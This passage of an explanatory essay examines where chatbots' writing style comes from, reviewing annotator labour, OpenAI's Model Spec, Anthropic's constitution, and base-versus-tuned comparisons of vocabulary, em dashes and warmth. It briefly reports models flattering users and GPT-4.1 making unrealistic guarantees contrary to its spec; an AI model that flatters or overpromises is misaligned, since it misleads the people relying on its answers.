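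Some of the people doing this work are highly educated and based in the United States. Slashdot quotes a WIRED report on GlobalLogic's "super raters", who needed a master's degree or a PhD and were typically writers, teachers and people from creative fields, some of them in Austin, Texas. WIRED also found internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using their ratings to train an automatic rater to replace them. If this works, a fairly small group of educated raters could influence many more judgments than they make themselves.

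Time pressure could lead annotators to follow the guidelines less closely. In May 2023 a contract worker for Appen, another data company, wrote to the US Congress that the pace of work would make Bard, Gemini's predecessor, "faulty" and "dangerous". The letter was about quality rather than tone, but a hurried annotator has more reason to rely on features that are quick to spot, such as a tidy list or a polite opening.

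### The campaign against preachiness

In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked training documents from projects for Google and Meta. Following instructions in the documents, freelancers on two platforms, Alignerr and Scale AI's Outlier, flagged chatbot answers that sounded "preachy" and sometimes rewrote them to remove any hint of lecturing or nudging. According to Business Insider, the companies hoped that friendlier bots would increase engagement and that users would stop feeling lectured.

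Such a rule should reduce moral commentary, unrequested advice and long explanations of why the assistant won't help. Its effect on warmth is harder to predict. A curt answer would satisfy the rule, but an annotator rewriting a judgmental reply could also reassure the user with something like the "no judgment, just holding space" that Murkett quoted. A rule against judging people could easily favour that sort of sentence, even if nobody at Google or Meta intended the assistant to sound Californian.

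The leak also shows that companies write down such preferences in some detail. Scale AI kept client projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes thousands of pages in 85 documents, including at least seven confidential manuals for work on Google's Bard. Meta's files included standards for how expressive a chatbot should sound and labelled audio clips for training its speech.

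### OpenAI's Model Spec before October 2026

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The first draft, from May 2024, brought together documentation the company was already using, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. By February 2025, OpenAI was describing the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. The guidelines it had published three years earlier mentioned little beyond clarity and kindness.

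The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had a long set of rules on tone and marked each rule with a level of authority. Two of these levels matter here. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a user can explicitly override a user-level principle, while a guideline is a weaker default that hints in the conversation can also override. The last column of the table is an inference from the spec's wording and OpenAI's examples.

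| Rule | Level | Likely effect on prose |
|---|---|---|
| "demonstrate warmth and gentleness" | User | More sympathy and validation of feelings |
| "generally hopeful and positive" | User | More encouragement, but less empty reassurance |
| "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend" | Guideline | More courtesy, less slang and intimacy |
| Avoid "purple prose", hyperbole and clichés | Guideline | Less advertising language |
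| Avoid "excessive hedging" | Guideline | Fewer disclaimers and apologies |
| Refusals should "never be preachy" | Guideline | Shorter refusals, less moral comment |

The rules for warmth and hope therefore had more authority than the rules for plain prose. OpenAI was also now discouraging hedging, which it had apparently encouraged in 2022, so anyone who attributes a habit to the guidelines needs to specify which year's version they mean.

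OpenAI illustrated the rules with approved and rejected answers, which are more revealing than the rules. In one example, a user is still grieving for a father who died the year before. The approved answer begins with sympathy, calls the feeling "completely natural", suggests a support group, a therapist or a journal, and offers to listen, which is close to the therapeutic manner that critics call Californian. The rejected answer tells the user to keep dwelling on it or move on. Almost anyone would choose the approved answer, so the pair shows little about how much warmth is too much. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases.

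In another example, a user says that Massachusetts is their favourite state. The approved answer calls it wonderful, with "so much history, beautiful coastlines, and charming towns". The rejected answers contain the same praise, but are wrong because they point out or hint that Massachusetts is technically a commonwealth. The example is about condescension, so its writer seems to have used brochure language simply because it felt like a normal way to reply. That is better evidence of an unexamined taste than any rule would be, though it doesn't show whether the taste came from California, advertising or an earlier model's drafts.

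The Spec also encouraged the invitations to keep talking that Murkett disliked. OpenAI told the assistant not to wrap up a conversation before the user did. If a user said thank you, the assistant could ask whether there was anything else. If a user mentioned plans to watch a movie, it was not supposed to say "Have fun", because that sounded like a goodbye. But an assistant helping with a task was supposed to limit follow-up questions to necessary clarifications, and it was supposed to say goodbye once the user had.

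Some of the critics' other complaints are about behaviour the company had prohibited. OpenAI rejected an answer about the weather that complimented the user's "sense of style", and one that told a struggling artist "I bet you're better than you think". If ChatGPT flatters people in this way, that behaviour is contrary to OpenAI's written rules, so the cause must be somewhere else in the training.

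OpenAI tried to avoid assuming that every user is American. When an American user asks whether all lives matter, the approved answer explains the phrase's political history, but the answer to the same question in Korean leaves this out. InstructGPT's annotators had a similar instruction not to assume that "football" means the American game. Both examples concern content rather than tone. The 2025 rules on approachability covered adjusting tone to the user's mood and the setting, but not how politeness differs between countries.

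### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI dropped most of these style rules on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists the values that now organise the Spec: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The clearest remaining instruction on tone is that the model shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

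Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found that OpenAI had removed or reduced passages on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity. He thinks this was a mistake, because "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire." This disagreement matters for the critics' claim because a company can remove warmth as a matter of taste if it is a style, but warm language may survive the loss of the rule if it expresses a value that training is meant to instil.

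Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that "care" includes following relevant social and professional norms. An assistant that did this well would let the Finnish user in Northwoods Sentinel's essay sit in silence. When an assistant can't tell where a user is from, it falls back on the manners its training has made most likely.

If models trained under the revised Spec are as warm as earlier ones, the old rules probably weren't the reason for the warmth. This is only a rough test, because OpenAI may still be training on preference data that annotators produced under earlier guidelines.

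### Anthropic's constitution and character training

Anthropic's main public document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is about Claude's character more than its behaviour in particular cases. The document says it "directly shapes Claude's behavior" and plays a crucial role in training. The evidence for this is unusually good. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its own values that wasn't in the system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the company had used the document in training. A model that can recite a text has learned from it, but that doesn't show how much the text affects its tone.

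In Claude's constitution, Anthropic lists warmth and directness among the traits it hopes Claude will have, and rejects flattery and the pursuit of engagement for its own sake. These aims are broad enough that a reserved writer and an effusive one could both claim to meet them, so whoever or whatever judges the answers has to decide what counts as warm.

In a 2024 post on character training, Anthropic described a method in which Claude does much of the judging. Claude writes messages that a user might send, writes several answers with a list of desired traits in view, and ranks the answers by how well they fit those traits. Anthropic then trains a reward model on the rankings. Its researchers choose the traits and check their effects. Because annotators don't compare the answers, they have no direct way to pass on their own English at this stage. The researchers' taste and any habits Claude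 already has can shape the style more directly.

The authorship of these documents gives the cultural claim some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. Askell was an author of the InstructGPT paper while at OpenAI, and she and Joe Carlsmith are the constitution's two lead authors. She is in charge of shaping Claude's character, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). The constitution also lists "several Claude models" as authors, and their cultural background is harder to state. If ChatGPT and Claude have similar manners, possible reasons include the shared city and the movement of a few specialists between companies.

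### From written rules to actual prose

Published rules show what a company wanted, but models often don't follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from published specifications, using the developers' own models as judges. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20%, though the exact figures call for some caution because AI judges have biases. In one example, GPT-4.1 broke OpenAI's rule on optimism by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the rule was never meant for, gave balanced encouragement. Constantin quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

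In the InstructGPT paper, the guidelines for the final evaluation told annotators that an answer should reject a false premise and shouldn't respond with "It's not totally clear". Yet when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT began, "There is no clear answer to this question", and went on to give several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. In the case of Nerdy's goblins, by contrast, training taught a habit that no instruction had asked for.

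A company can also change a model's tone without publishing the instructions behind the change. In its February 2026 release notes, OpenAI told users to expect GPT-5.2 Instant's answers to be "more measured and grounded in tone". Outsiders can't tell from this description of the result whether OpenAI rewrote its annotator guidelines, adjusted a reward or changed the examples.

Public specifications have become more common, and Microsoft published its own in September 2026. They are still so new that *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write one. They are also more general than the manuals that annotators use. OpenAI disclosed so little about how it collected its feedback that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on whose culture the method reflects, had to rely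 on details from the earlier InstructGPT project.

Most of what outsiders know about other companies' manuals comes from leaks, which are a haphazard sample. One leaked set of Meta standards, more than 200 pages long, describes for staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour was acceptable. Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, was appalled by the contents but called such documents some of the best available descriptions of how these systems should behave. The Meta document covered risky content, so it may contain little about style, such as whether an assistant should open with a compliment.

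## Comparing models before and after final training

Most companies keep their annotator manuals private, but some publish versions of a model from before and after final training, so outsiders can compare how they write. Meta does this with Llama, Google with Gemma and the Allen Institute with Olmo. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the base models behind their current assistants, so most of the evidence is about models other than ChatGPT and Claude.

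To compare the models, researchers usually split a human-written text in two and have the base model and the tuned model each continue the first half. A program then counts grammatical features in both continuations and in the person's own second half. If the base model's counts are close to the person's and the tuned model's are not, final training is the likely cause of the difference, because both models had the same pre-training.

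### Denser prose and favourite words

Alex Reinhart and colleagues ran this test on a large scale in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2025). They assembled two collections of 12,000 English texts each, including academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, podcast transcripts and television scripts. They used about 500 words of each text as a prompt, asked the models to write 500 more in the same style, tone and diction, and kept the next 500 words of the original for comparison. They tested two sizes of Llama 3, each before and after final training, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini.

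The researchers counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber, ranging from word length to types of clause. The tuned models wrote denser, more noun-heavy prose than people did. They used two to five times as many present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility" in GPT-4o's description of a fighter. They also used about twice as many nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". The Llama base models used both at rates closer to those of people.

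Final training also changed vocabulary. The larger tuned Llama used "unease" 63 times as often as people did, "palpable" 47 times and "camaraderie" 24 times. Its base version most overused "bananas" and "paperback", apparently by chance. The smaller base model most overused "Deborah", largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one text. GPT-4o used "tapestry" in 23% of its texts. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human or Is It AI?*, Reinhart says that people adapt their style to the situation, whereas models "write a certain way".

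The researchers also trained a classifier to use the 66 features to identify which of seven sources had produced a text. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. In most of its mistakes, it confused two sizes of the same version, such as the small and large tuned Llamas. Making the model almost nine times bigger therefore changed its style less than final training did.

This is strong evidence that final training gives a model a recognisable voice. If "palpable" came from web text, the base models would also overuse it. Researchers can use the same comparison to track particular words, as Juzek and Ward did for Llama, or the growth of cultural defaults. The evidence for GPT-4o is less direct because it has no public base version to compare it with. Reinhart and colleagues add that companies document their final training too poorly for anyone to identify the cause more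 precisely.

### More formal than Californian

The participial clauses and nominalizations in these results are typical of formal, information-heavy writing, so they don't quite match the casual voice critics describe. The vocabulary fits the complaint better, as Reinhart and colleagues suggest that "tapestry", "vibrant" and "solace" reflect a tendency toward grand but hollow summaries, which is close to what critics mean by uplift and polish.

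Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, measured the contrast between casual and formal prose more directly. Biber had found that certain features tend to occur together, and had grouped them into six dimensions:

| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, with many uses of "you", present-tense verbs and short words | Informational |
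| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Dependent on the situation | Explicit about what it refers to |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot | Carefully integrated |

The researchers had 16 models continue texts from a collection of contemporary British English. On each dimension, they divided a model's average departure from the human continuation by a measure of how much human texts themselves vary:

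$$b_d = \frac{\text{average of (human second half} - \text{model's continuation)}}{\text{standard error of (human second half} - \text{human first half)}}$$

The denominator is needed because people don't keep their style constant either. On average, the second halves of the human texts were 1.5 points more informational than the first halves. A model's overall score is $\sqrt{b_1^2 + \dots + b_6^2}$, and a lower score means a closer imitation.

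The base version of Llama 3.1 405B imitated the human texts best, differing from them about as much as the two halves of those texts differed from each other. Davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, also did well. Most models moved towards informational and explicit prose, and so away from the casual style that the critics describe.

Bjarnason considers explicitness the most American thing about chatbots and attributes it to pre-training. Davinci-002 moved much less towards explicitness than most of the tuned models, which suggests that pre-training alone is not the cause. But Biber's dimension concerns grammar, so it captures only part of what Bjarnason meant.

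One example in the paper matches the critics' complaint much more closely. A memoirist recalls saying "Hope so!" as a kind of apology in advance. Llama continued in the same hesitant voice, while GPT-4.5 wrote that real hope is "brave, grounding, life-giving". Counting pronouns and clauses would miss most of what makes that phrase sound therapeutic.

The task may also explain why the tuned models seem formal here and chatty elsewhere. The same model can write dense prose when it continues an essay and open a reply to a user with a compliment. Neither study counted compliments or reassurance in answers to ordinary questions, which would be the most direct test of the critics' claim.

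### Without a sample to copy

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, object that having a model continue 500 words of human text mostly tests its pre-training, because those words already show it how to write. They instead described a situation to seven tuned models and let them work out the appropriate style. The situations covered five registers: conversation, introductions to academic papers, wikiHow instructions, short stories and BBC news.

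The researchers represented each text by 67 of Biber's features. They then measured the distance between the set of human texts and each model's set using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In every register, every model was much further from the human texts than two samples of human texts were from each other. The gap was especially large for conversation, where all seven models used less involved language than real speakers. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually reduced the gap only a little.

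All the models overused nominalizations and participial clauses in all five registers, except the Qwen models in stories. These habits therefore don't depend on the continuation task. The study can't show when the models acquired them, because the researchers left out base models, which tend not to follow instructions. At least in the story-writing task, the researchers also made each reply start with "Certainly, here is my answer:", which could itself have made the models write more like assistants.

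Nieth and colleagues suspect that more tuning moves a model's style further from human writing. Apertus, an open model tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to human writing than Llama 3.3, tuned on more than 10 million, in every register except conversation. But the two models differ in pre-training too, so this is much weaker evidence than a comparison between two versions of the same model.

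### Em dashes

Final training probably stopped Llama 3.1 8B from using em dashes. In *The Last Fingerprint*, the base model used only four, or 0.49 per 1,000 words, and the tuned version used none in its essays. That difference alone could be luck, because if both versions had the same low rate, all four would appear in the base model's sample about one time in twenty. But the tuned version also used none in roughly 20,000 words of a larger test.

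In that larger test, twelve assistants were asked to write 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, once without restrictions and once with an instruction to use flowing prose with no headings, lists or bold type. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words for six of the assistants.

| Model | No restrictions | Prose only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
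| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (tuned) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by people had an average em dash rate of 3.23, but individual essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 was within the human range. However, its em dash use was notably hard to suppress. In a further test, an explicit ban only reduced its rate from 11.51 to 3.86.

Freeburg's paper argues that the dash is left over from markdown, the simple formatting code common on technical websites. Markdown uses dashes to separate items, and a model that can't use headings or bullets may instead use the one kind of dash that is also ordinary punctuation. On this account, the tendency to use dashes comes from web text, and RLHF strengthens or weakens it.

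The Llama comparison supports the second half of that account, though it shows only a decrease. The differences between companies are weaker evidence, because their pre-training data may differ too. Goedecke, for example, has suggested that the dashes come from digitised nineteenth-century books. The paper also cites some evidence of deliberate adjustment, a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had changed ChatGPT's em-dash rate in response to users' preferences.

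### Warmth, stage by stage

Some of the clearest figures on warmth come from fiction. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, had the Allen Institute's Olmo 32B continue short stories, including 3,023 from The New Yorker. The institute publishes its models after each stage of training, so the researchers could compare the base model with versions after SFT, after DPO, and after a last round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A classifier then labelled the emotion of every sentence. These are the results for the New Yorker stories:

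| Share of sentences | Human authors | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 6.4% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Anger and other conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |

Warm sentences, which include admiration, caring and gratitude, became nearly four times as common, as the critics would expect, but the human writers were still slightly warmer than the final model. Conflict almost disappeared and neutral narration took over, which was a much larger change. That fits Lambert's complaint about bland prose tuned for an average user better than it fits the idea of an effusive Californian.

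In Li and colleagues' figures, the final model was further from human writing than the base model only on neutral sentences. It was closer on conflict and surprise, because the base model had been so melodramatic. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that the final model was further from human writing on these emotions. The base model's percentages also describe much shorter passages, of about six sentences compared with about 42 for the final model.

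The changes in the table came from more than one stage. SFT removed most of the conflict and added most of the warmth, DPO halved the surprise, and the last round changed little. Results for other Olmo models are also mixed. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how many ways of continuing a story a model treats as plausible at each step. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, SFT reduced that number by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT.

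In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed two sequences of final training and found that each model's own conventions emerged during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training then strengthened some and weakened others. The 18 current models they compared differed most in how their answers open and close. On their scale, 1 means two models differ no more than two answers from the same model do, and 0 means they differ as much as random pairs of answers. Openings scored 0.12 and closings 0.10, while overall meaning scored 0.91.

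Compliments and offers of further help usually appear in openings and closings. If these conventions also start in SFT, the example conversations may shape style more than Lambert's textbook suggests.

### The effect of the prompt

A base model and an assistant can't easily work from the same prompt. When Milička and colleagues gave tuned models only an excerpt, the models tended to answer its questions, summarise it or rate it. The researchers therefore instructed the tuned models to continue in the same manner and style, while the base models received only the text. That instruction could account for some of the apparent effect of final training.

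Prompts can change style a great deal. Milička and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in November 2023. Its prose was then closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own prose under the short instruction.

To test the prompt's effect, Li and colleagues gave the Olmo base model the same written instruction as the tuned versions. For the New Yorker stories, the combined share of conflict and surprise fell from 79% to 69%, compared with 21% in the final model, so the instruction accounts for about a sixth of the drop. It accounts for a much larger share of the drop in stylistic variety between stories, from 3.0 times the human level to 0.7 with the instruction alone and 0.37 after final training. In the other two story collections, the instruction made little difference to either measure.

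In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base and tuned models the same human-written openings, with an extra instruction for the tuned ones. They then ran the resulting texts through AI-writing detectors. One detector, Pangram, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. The researchers also gave three tuned models the same plain prompt as the base models, without the extra instruction. Detectors still flagged the tuned models' texts more often than the base models', by 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 31 for Qwen2.5 7B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B.

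Final training therefore has an effect beyond that of the prompt, though its size varies widely between models. The detectors don't show which traits marked the texts as AI-written, and their makers presumably trained them largely on assistants' prose. But Anand and colleagues also found the same order with a simpler measure. In all five genres they tested, human continuations shared the longest runs of words with a large collection of text from before 2023, followed by those of base models and then tuned models.

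Recent base models may have learned from web pages that assistants wrote, so they are not an entirely clean starting point. This is why Milička and colleagues valued davinci-002, which they compare to steel made before atomic tests contaminated the atmosphere. If a newer base model has already picked up some of ChatGPT's style, comparing it with its tuned version will understate how much of that style originally came from final training.

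### What a difference can't identify

Even a perfectly fair comparison would show only that a change occurred somewhere in final training, which has many parts. Li and colleagues list several possible causes of the flatness they found, including example conversations written in task-oriented prose and annotators who prefer conventional stories. Any of these would produce the same before-and-after difference.

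Comparing individual training stages only partly shows where a habit came from, because a stage's data can include the output of another company's models. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the SFT data for one version of Olmo 3 contains about 2.2 million examples, some of which come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Its DPO data includes pairs that a GPT model judged. If that version of Olmo learned to praise its users during SFT, the habit could reflect the Allen Institute's taste or OpenAI's. If it reflects OpenAI's, it might come from OpenAI's guidelines or from the English of OpenAI's annotators.

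Anand and colleagues conclude that a stronger test would keep the base model fixed and change one part of the final training at a time. Researchers did this for formatting when they planted preferences for lists and bold type. To isolate the influence of annotators' English, a developer would have to train the same base model twice under the same guidelines, with annotators from a different country each time.

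## Whether annotators pass on their own English

The idea that annotators pass on their own English to assistants became popular mostly because of the word "delve". In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that a stranger's email had used the word and that this was a sign of ChatGPT. TheCable (2024), a Nigerian news site, collected the replies from Nigerians, one of whom called the word "normal regular parlance" in Nigeria. Another user said that people who learn English from written texts tend to use "written-first" words.

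A week later Alex Hern linked "delve" to the workers who train chatbots, in a Guardian column that Elezea's *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* quotes. According to Hern, AI companies need hundreds of thousands of hours of feedback and buy it where English-speaking workers are cheap. "Delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and Hern thinks the workers used it in the examples they provided, resulting in an AI that "writes slightly like an African".

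Nigerian annotators would need only a slight preference for the word for this explanation to hold, because training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. But they would also need to have done a good share of the annotation, and OpenAI's partial survey of its InstructGPT annotators found no Nigerians.

### Two explanations without annotators

Nigerian usage could also have reached the models through the web. ayjay (2025), in *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?*, quotes an essay suggesting that some apparent machine habits may be Nigerian ones, because models learn from almost the entire internet and Nigeria has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations. Hern's evidence concerns how common "delve" is on "the African web", so it fits this explanation about as well as the one involving annotators.

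Base models give some reason to doubt the web explanation, as they did for "palpable". In answers that Chooi collected, the Llama 2 base model used "delve" once in about 257,000 words, and the Llama 3.1 base model used it twice in about 244,000. The tuned versions used it seven and twelve times in similar amounts of text. These counts are tiny, but Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, also found that the word is rare in likely training text. "Delves" appeared less than once per million words in Wikipedia and in a large collection of text that was mostly news, compared with 183 times per million in scientific abstracts written by GPT-3.5.

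In December 2025 the Kenyan writer Marcus Olang gave a different account of the resemblance in *im kenyan i dont write like chatgpt*. After Olang had worked on a proposal for days, a reader asked for a rewrite with "a more human touch". Olang concedes that Kenyan professional prose does share ChatGPT's balanced sentences, its "furthermore" and "moreover", and its groups of three.

Olang attributes these habits to the composition paper in the exam that Kenyan children took at the end of primary school. Pupils had forty minutes, and the mark could determine which high school they went to. Teachers wanted a proverb at the start, a conclusion that returned to it, and as many impressive words as possible, such as "strode purposefully" instead of "walked". Olang traces this English to the colonial administrators, missionaries and headmasters who brought it to Kenya.

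On this account, ChatGPT sounds Kenyan because it learned from the same kind of writing that Kenyan teachers held up as a model, such as old books, academic papers and legal documents. Annotators play no part, so although Olang's essay is good testimony that the two styles are alike, it doesn't support Hern's explanation of why. The traits Olang lists are also formal, so they may well help explain why assistants sound stiff, but they have little to do with the warmth and uplift that critics call Californian.

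### How Nigerian the words are

Nigerians do seem to use "delve" more than Americans. Chooi counted it five times in about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and 22 times in about 7 million words of American English, or 12.5 and 3.1 times per million. Five is not many. But if Nigerians used the word at the American rate, a collection of that size would contain five or more examples only about one time in a hundred. (One fond writer could still account for several of them.)

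Juzek and Ward looked at a larger set of words and found no such pattern. They picked out 21 words that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, and that ChatGPT also overused. The list includes "intricate", "realm", "underscores" and several forms of "delve". They looked for these words in the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different national varieties, and found no evidence that they were especially common in any variety.

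That result doesn't support Hern's explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because most of the collections contain only about a million words, too few to learn much from about a word that people use a few times per million. The result is also compatible with Chooi's count, because "delve" could be more common in Nigeria even if the other words on the list aren't.

ChatGPT used "delve" much more than Nigerians do. GPT-3.5's abstracts contained "delve", "delves" or "delved" about 209 times per million words, nearly 17 times the rate in Chooi's Nigerian texts. The comparison is rough because scientific abstracts are a special genre. Still, a model that only imitated Nigerian writers would use the word far less than ChatGPT did, so something must have amplified the habit, wherever it came from.

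The words ChatGPT overuses have also changed faster than any dialect could. When Juzek and Ward repeated their test with GPT-4o mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. They suggest that OpenAI may have intervened, that annotators may have reacted to the overuse, or that their method may account for part of the difference. Even if Nigerian annotators were the source of "delves", the rise of "underscore" probably has another cause.

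### What raters in India and Africa preferred

People don't necessarily want an AI to use every word that is common in their country, so Juzek and Ward also tested preferences directly. For the 2024 paper, they showed 201 people in India pairs of abstracts about the same study. In each pair, GPT-3.5 had written one abstract with at least three of the 21 words and the other with none.

The raters slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The preference came from pairs in which one abstract used "delve" in its first sentence, where raters chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they very slightly preferred the abstracts with the words. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. They also think that forcing the words into a text made it worse, since a word like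 "surpasses" doesn't improve an abstract that has no use for it.

Their next experiment, in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), avoided some of these problems. Juzek and Ward first looked for words that became more common in final training. They gave the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model the first halves of 9,853 abstracts and compared the continuations. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, an increase of about 8,300%. The percentage is so large mainly because the base model hardly used the word, perhaps only once. The figures for "underscore", which rose from 4.3 to 124.9 per million, are more reliable.

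Some words are on the list by accident. "Radar" rose by about 2,600% because several of the abstracts were about radar and the tuned model stayed on that subject. But the list also includes 28 of the 32 words that researchers had already described as typical of AI.

Juzek and Ward then gave each word a score, its percentage increase divided by 1,000, and added up the scores of the words in a text. Each "nuanced" added 8.3 points and each "underscore" added 2.8. The tuned Llama wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. The researchers discarded versions that were too long or too short and any that contained one of the 21 notorious words, including "delve". For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a version with a very high score with one that had a very low score. The high scores averaged 7.2 and the low scores 1.7.

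They recruited 400 people from countries where English is an official or widely used language, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Then they excluded nearly half:

| Reason for exclusion | People |
|---|---|
| Rated fewer than 10 of the 25 pairs | 11 |
| Failed a hidden attention check | 158 |
| Rated too many pairs too fast | 18 |
| Remaining | 213 |

The remaining participants chose the high-scoring version in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. Juzek and Ward note that other online studies have lost similar numbers of participants. But the exclusions may have removed some of the effect they were looking for, because one of their hypotheses is that hurried annotators treat certain words as a sign of quality, and the checks were designed to remove hurried annotators.

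The result is also less secure than it looks. The main test found a less than one in a hundred chance of seeing such a preference by luck alone, but it treated every rating as independent, even though each person gave up to 20. A second analysis allowed for differences between people and between pairs, but it tested whether the average of 0.524 differed from zero. It should have tested for a difference from 0.5, which would mean no preference. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the average is about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5. Chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in eight.

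When the high-scoring version in a pair contained "nuanced", raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward hadn't planned this comparison, and they suggest that the word stood out to raters, as "delve" had. The result is still awkward for their hypothesis, because these pairs should have shown the preference most clearly. "Nuanced" had the largest increase of any word in final training, and a single use added more to a text's score than the average high-scoring text received in total.

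Perhaps raters liked the word until AI made it tiresome. If so, experiments on people who have been reading ChatGPT for years can't fully recreate the choices of the annotators who trained it.

Even if the 52.4% is right, it isn't evidence about African English in particular, because Juzek and Ward had no comparison group, a limitation they acknowledge. Raters in Ohio or Yorkshire might have preferred the same texts by the same margin. The cause could be dialect or location, but it could also be age, since the participants were about 30 on average and many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. It could also be the task, if people who skim an unfamiliar text judge it by its vocabulary.

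The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that annotators' preferences affect an assistant's vocabulary than that these preferences are Nigerian or Kenyan.

### Before and after Remotasks left Nigeria

Chooi used a change in the workforce to look for the annotators' influence in the models themselves. In March 2024, Scale AI's platform Remotasks cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan, as the journalist Jon Gold reported from an investigation by Rest of World. *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024) reports that a payment company began investigating workers' earnings in December 2023 and later froze their accounts, and that Remotasks closed their Remotasks accounts for good on March 9. One of the people Okinyi interviewed could no longer pay rent, and another needed the money for a sick child's medical bills.

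Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, before the closure, and Llama 3.1 in July 2024, four months after it. Chooi reasoned that Nigerians probably helped train the tuned version of Llama 2 but not that of Llama 3.1. Chooi left out Llama 3, which appeared only a month after the closure. If annotators pass on their English, final training should have moved Llama 2, but not Llama 3.1, towards Nigerian English.

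Annotators had an opportunity to pass on their own English. Meta's paper on the earlier model, *Llama 2* (2023), says the company asked them to write answers that were "informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless". Those criteria don't specify whether to write "it is" or "it's", so an annotator could meet them and still write in the English they learned at school.

Chooi had the base and tuned versions of both models answer the same two sets of test questions. The next step was to count every pair of neighbouring words in the answers, such as "it is" or "of the", and to compare the counts with those from the Nigerian and American collections. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance. If $P$ and $Q$ are the shares of each word pair in two collections, and $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, the distance is

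$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)}$$

KL is the measure of difference that RLHF uses as a penalty, here with logarithms to base 2. The distance is 0 if each word pair has the same relative frequency in both collections and 1 if the collections have no pairs in common. For example, if a language had only two word pairs, and one writer split them 50–50 and another 90–10, the distance would be 0.38.

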